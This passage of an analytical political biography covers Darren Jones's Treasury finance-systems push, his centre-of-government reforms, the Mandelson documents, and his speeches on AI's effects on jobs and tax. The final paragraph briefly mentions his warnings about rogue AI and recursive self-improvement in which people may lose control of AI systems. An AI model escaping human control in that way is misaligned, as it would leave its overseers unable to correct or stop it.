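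Officials told him that he could not do it because departments were constitutionally accountable to Parliament, not to the Treasury, according to Politics.co.uk's *Darren Jones*, which covers evidence he gave to MPs in October 2026.

They had a serious point, because Treasury ministers who could watch every programme would be tempted to intervene, and a department's accounting officer might then have to defend the ministers' decision. The accounting officer, normally the department's most senior civil servant, is personally responsible to Parliament for how it uses public money. James Bowler, the Treasury's permanent secretary, told a House of Commons committee that accounting officers sign their accounts "not as their institution, but as individuals". Hillier saw the danger too, and told Jones sarcastically that she was sure departments were thrilled that the Treasury would have its eye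 on everything all the time.

But this argument is about who makes decisions, and Jones was asking to see figures. The Treasury already collected departments' forecasts, budgets and spending to date, and he wanted the same kind of information sooner and in more detail, for each programme. Rules about when the Treasury could intervene would have met the officials' concern without withholding this information from it.

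Jones got round the objection by collecting as much authority as he could. He won the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Cabinet and put money for the project in the spending review. The Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, wrote to every Secretary of State and permanent secretary, saying he expected them to be accountable for connecting their systems to the Treasury's. On 11 June Jones announced all this in a written statement to Parliament (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2025). He later said he had wanted it on the public record so that "no one could get rid of it". He also wrote to the chair of the Public Accounts Committee and copied in every other select committee chair (Markson, *Treasury working with departments to build integrated finance system*, 2025).

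Departments were to begin by auditing their existing systems. Jones told the Treasury Committee that the work would take two to three years, which Hillier thought optimistic. Jones left the Treasury on 1 September, less than three months after the statement. By his account, he had to "push and push and push" to get even a pilot, and the Treasury gave it a lower priority after he left.

This is only Jones's account, and his successors may have had good reasons for the delay. The government still has the problem he described. In October 2026 it said that its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). This supports his diagnosis more than his complaint about the delay, because the new system would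 not have been ready by then even on his timetable.

Jones had offered departments higher spending limits in return for giving the Treasury a live view of their spending. Departments got the higher limits in April 2026, but the Treasury did not have the live view. In 2018 Jones had wanted a law to protect his proposed data ethics board because a later minister might lose interest in it. His finance project had a letter, a budget and a written statement behind it, but none of these obliged the next Chief Secretary to pursue it.

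## Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the return to the back benches, 2025 to 2026

On 1 September 2025 Starmer moved Jones to Downing Street in the new post of Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister. Jones was to push forward the policies Starmer cared about most and report directly to him. A few days later Starmer also made him Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, which put him in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other departments. He also became Minister for Intergovernmental Relations, dealing with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

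The new post was meant to get decisions carried out. Jones thought Whitehall had too many priorities, layers of approval and people entitled to an opinion, and too few people entitled to decide. At the Treasury he could refuse a department money, but in the new post he had no budgets to hand out and relied on the Prime Minister's backing.

Jones told business leaders in June 2026 that he was the government's chief operating officer, with "28 different businesses with 28 different bosses", according to Guido Fawkes (2026), a right-wing political blog. The comparison slightly overstates his authority, because a company's chief operating officer can usually overrule the head of a division, while Secretaries of State run their own departments and only the Prime Minister can sack them. Jones could press them as long as they thought Starmer would support him.

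### Priorities, a dashboard and pay

Jones explained his method on 1 July 2026 at the annual conference of the think tank Re:State. The transcript is in the Cabinet Office's *Remaking the state* (2026). Speaking at the head office of BT, his old employer, he told the audience that he was "potentially redundant in a couple of weeks". He had prepared some policy announcements but was not allowed to make them because the government was about to change.

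Jones had started by cutting each department's list of top priorities for the Prime Minister to two or three. The department and the centre then agreed which figures would measure progress and which ministers and officials would be responsible. The results went on a single "integrated delivery dashboard", with a colour rating for each priority. If the priority were shorter hospital waits, for example, the health department would have to agree the measure in advance, so it could not choose a flattering one later.

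Jones enjoyed the arguments this caused about why a department had scored amber-green and what it would have to do to reach green. These could be useful, but they also give officials a reason to negotiate easy measures at the start. A score is only useful if the measures behind it were well chosen, and the department negotiating them usually knows far more about the subject than the people at the centre.

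He also changed how the government judged its most senior officials. When he arrived, some departments had set no performance targets for the previous year. In others, permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, had often written the targets without their Secretary of State. Jones required top officials to have targets and wanted those targets to reflect ministers' priorities, including the Prime Minister's.

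Jones made cash bonuses larger but fewer. In June 2026 he announced that pay rises across the senior civil service would depend on performance, which he called one of the biggest changes to its pay in decades.

The case for the pay change is strong where an official can affect the result, but weaker for work that takes five years or depends on several departments. An official whose pay depends on a minister's favourite project may also be slower to say that it is failing. Jones would presumably answer that officials already have a duty to carry out the elected government's policies, and that they were not noticeably candid under vague targets. He left office a month after announcing the change, so his successors will have to find out whether it works.

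### Why the missions failed

Starmer had come to power promising "mission-led government", in which mission boards would pursue long-term goals such as faster growth and cleaner energy. On 20 October 2026 the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee asked Jones what had gone wrong. Its Conservative chair, Simon Hoare, asked when the idea "got its death certificate".

Jones conceded that it had not worked. He said the boards produced "a lot of process", and the money went to departments because officials advised that a board could not answer to Parliament for it. He also blamed a civil service reluctant to change and the short careers of ministers, who last perhaps two years in a job. He himself had spent 14 months in one post and less than 11 in the next. He did not blame Starmer or any other minister, according to Politics.co.uk's *Darren Jones*. This also spared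 Jones himself, since he had settled departments' budgets.

The officials' advice had a sound basis, because Parliament votes money to each department for particular purposes and the department's accounting officer answers for it. If a board of five ministers had £500 million to reduce youth crime and wasted half of it, the Home Secretary could blame the Education Secretary, who could blame the board. If the Home Office held the money, one minister and one official would have to answer for the loss.

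The drawback is that the Home Office may spend the money on its own priorities. But governments have found ways to share money. For example, several departments have drawn on a common fund for preventing conflict abroad, each accounting for its own part. The rules make joint spending awkward, so the missions needed a Prime Minister and a Treasury willing to put up with that.

When officials told Jones that the constitution prevented something, he often replied that it was unwritten and added, "So if I decide to do something, it changes." This is a poor argument because some of the rules on public money, including the requirement for each department to have an accounting officer, are in Acts of Parliament, which a minister cannot change just by deciding to. Conventions can change, but normally because other people accept the new practice.

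He had a stronger case when he objected to civil servants presenting their own interpretation of the constitution to ministers as final. During his struggle over the Treasury's finance systems, a letter from the Cabinet Secretary had removed a supposed constitutional barrier.

Jones told the committee that he had tried three times to abolish the Cabinet Office, where he was a minister, and had not been allowed to. In his view, the department did too much, and Number 10 was a "sealed unit" whose staff did not work with the Cabinet Office's. He thought a proper office of the Prime Minister would help if the government set it up well.

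### Digital identity

Jones also became the minister responsible for digital identity, one of the government's most disputed technology policies, when the Cabinet Office took charge of it in autumn 2025. Starmer had announced in September that people would need a digital identity, held on a phone, to prove their right to work in Britain.

Nearly three million people signed a petition against the ID scheme. Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch, feared that the state would demand the ID in more and more situations. Other critics worried about hackers and about people without smartphones. Another objection was that employers already had to check that new staff could work legally, and those who ignored the old check would probably ignore the new one.

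The dispute was mainly about compulsion, much as Jones's 2019 case against facial recognition had been mainly about consent. In January 2026 the government gave way and said workers could prove their status by other digital means.

Burnham's government cancelled the scheme, and Jones replied that it had never been funded. In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility had estimated its cost at about £1.8 billion over three years and noted that the government had not identified specific funding for it. Jones's reply was fair to Burnham's critics, though it also reflected rather badly on the government he had served. His spending review had fixed departments' budgets three months before Starmer announced the scheme, so he probably knew better than most ministers how hard it would be to find the money.

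### The Mandelson documents

For much of 2026 Jones had to answer in the Commons for the government's handling of Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister. Starmer had appointed Mandelson ambassador to Washington and dismissed him in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On 4 February 2026 MPs passed a humble address, a formal request to the monarch, calling for the government's documents on Mandelson's appointment and dismissal, and relevant communications.

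The government published documents on 11 March and again on 1 June. It held back a few at the request of the Metropolitan Police and said it would publish them when the police agreed. It also refused to release the information gathered for Mandelson's security vetting, but gave a summary and the recommendation to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Jones argued that people would stop answering vetting questions honestly if they expected their answers to be published. The committee's chair, Lord Beamish, agreed that the full vetting file should stay private.

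On 3 June, in his eleventh update to MPs, Jones spoke about his own conduct. The MP for Pontypridd, a former victims minister, had just described what Epstein's victims had suffered and the culture that protected powerful men. In *Closing Statement on the Humble Address*, Jones (2026) said he did not think he had consciously ignored the stories about Mandelson, and that nobody had warned him. But he said he had "at best subconsciously" treated Mandelson differently because he believed Mandelson had influence and power in the Labour Party.

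He then said that he had, in part, benefited from the relationship since becoming an MP. He apologised to the House and the victims, and offered to meet them.

Jones volunteered more than ministers usually do, but his apology did not explain what the benefit had been, so it is hard to judge how serious the admission was. The admission also put him in an uncomfortable position, because he was telling the House that the government had disclosed what it should about a man whose favour had helped Jones's own career.

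### AI and the trainee solicitor

The next evening Jones spoke at a dinner of the CBI, the employers' organisation, and gave his fullest known account in office of what AI might do to work. He began with the more than one million young people not in education, employment or training. He said AI could now do most of his work as a trainee solicitor much better than he had, but that his firm had paid him to do it because it was investing in the lawyer he might become.

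If firms automate simple tasks, they may stop hiring the people who learn from doing them. Jones called this "a future capacity problem". A law firm could save money on trainees for years before noticing that it has too few experienced solicitors. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors do the training, since it can hire their staff later.

He also worried that if more wealth came from technology and less from people's work, the government might not have enough taxpayers to pay for out-of-work benefits. He said this was "not a problem right now" but could become one in the decade ahead. He asked technology companies to work with the government on answers, but the request involved little commitment from either side.

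The blog Guido Fawkes reported that Jones had blamed AI for youth unemployment. The quotations do not support that, because he was describing what would happen if entry-level jobs disappeared. The blog's other criticism, that the government had made young people more expensive to employ, is stronger. Jones had been at the Treasury when the government raised employers' national insurance, a payroll tax.

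### Out of government

By then Starmer was losing control of his party. Jones was chairing a national security discussion in one of the government's crisis rooms when his staff told him in a note that John Healey had resigned as Defence Secretary. Jones told LabourList (2026), a website for Labour supporters, that this was when he realised Starmer could not recover.

Jones said that enough MPs had supported him to put him on the leadership ballot, but that standing "just didn't feel right". Because he did not stand, he never had to prove that support. At the CBI dinner he had already taken a position on an issue that divided the party, criticising Wes Streeting and the growing Labour campaign to rejoin the European Union, which he called "the lazy answer". Although he had opposed Brexit, he now thought that Britain would lose some competitive advantage by rejoining, including the freedom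 to set its own regulations, and that it should follow EU rules only where that suited it.

Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. That day, Jones left the government and his post of Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister ceased to exist. Healey returned as Chancellor. Louise Haigh took the main job at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet* (2026). She had spoken in Jones's 2019 debate on facial recognition.

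Jones had considered giving up his seat at the next election. He told LabourList in September that recent events had changed his mind: "I feel I'm not done yet". He denied that he would form a new faction and said he would like to return to the Cabinet one day, though he wanted "a breather" first.

### The Haddington lecture

Jones kept speaking about AI during his breather. In September he warned that a sudden loss of jobs could "crack" the British economy and cause a populist backlash, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). He developed the argument on 30 November in the John P Mackintosh Memorial Lecture at Haddington, near Edinburgh. An abridged text, *A modern Britain* (Jones, 2026), appeared four days later in the journal of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank.

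The lecture covers AI, climate change and defence. Jones linked all three to the question of what would happen if growth stopped reaching workers and the Treasury. Labour had long assumed that it could grow the economy, tax the proceeds and spend them on public services.

His reasoning about AI centres on wages and tax. People spend their wages and pay tax on them, and the tax pays for schools, hospitals and benefits. If companies use AI to produce more with fewer people, output can rise while wages and the tax on them fall. More people then need support from a government with less money to provide it.

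Jones took his figures from the Windfall Trust. AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, depending on how quickly companies adopted it. This could reduce tax from workers by up to £50 billion and add up to £20 billion to welfare spending. He added these to get £70 billion, which he said was more than the defence budget for 2025–26.

That total is the sum of two maximums, so it is the worst case in the range. If both maximums assume seven million workers, and the cost rises in proportion to their number, one million workers would cost about £10 billion. That would still seriously strain the public finances, but the defence budget was a little over £60 billion, so the comparison holds only near the top of the range.

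The trust's interest in extreme cases is another reason for caution. Ghelani (2026) writes in *Navigating the social and economic implications of AI* that it was founded in 2025 to prepare society for AI that creates enormous wealth by taking over a wide range of human tasks. That possibility should be studied, but an upper limit from such work is not a forecast. The IPPR's own scenarios range from eight million British jobs lost to none, as Powell (2026) notes in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*.

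The £50 billion also covers only tax from workers, and some of the loss could come back as tax on profits. Income tax and national insurance for a finance administrator earning £30,000 come to about £8,600 at 2026–27 rates, including the employer's share. If the company replaces her with an AI service costing £5,000 a year and keeps the savings as profit, it could pay about £7,200 more in corporation tax. The Treasury would then lose only about £1,400 in direct tax, though it might have to pay her benefits and would collect less when she cut her spending.

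If the AI service costs £25,000, the company saves much less and pays only about £2,200 in extra corporation tax. Most of the money goes to the supplier, which is probably American. This is why the first risk in the lecture is so closely tied to the second, Jones's warning that Britain could become "a sophisticated customer of American technology", with wealth generated in Britain and taxed elsewhere. Powell adds that Britain is especially exposed because so much of its tax comes from finance and professional services, which AI could disrupt most. She suggests preparing taxes on AI companies, higher corporation tax and public investment funds that would own shares in AI businesses.

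Jones wanted Britain to create its own AI businesses and the government to make the change "pro-worker". He rejected turning AI off, which he thought would leave Britain poorer than its competitors, and leaving it to the market, which he compared to the deindustrialisation that scarred parts of the country. He accepted that new jobs would appear, but worried about people caught in the transition. He said some companies were considering replacing staff who had 10 to 15 years' experience with younger, cheaper people who were better at using AI. In June he had worried about the young losing out. Both could happen, in different companies, and the two groups would need different help.

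The government was calmer, saying in a written answer published two weeks before the lecture that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Employment*). It was watching for effects on entry-level jobs, offering free training in AI skills, and giving £23 million to a new AI Economics Institute to study the issue.

Jones was talking about the years ahead, so this does not contradict him, but it is not very reassuring either. Powell points out that several large companies, including BT, had already attributed significant job cuts to AI. This is not proof, because companies may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that business is bad. But it is hard to answer her larger point that clear data will arrive only once the disruption is well under way, while new taxes and benefits take years to prepare.

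Before he turned to the economy, Jones spoke of the dangers of rogue AI, cyber-attacks and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves and people may begin to lose control of them. He called these serious questions and expected them to be a major subject of debate in 2027. On the day of the lecture, Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).
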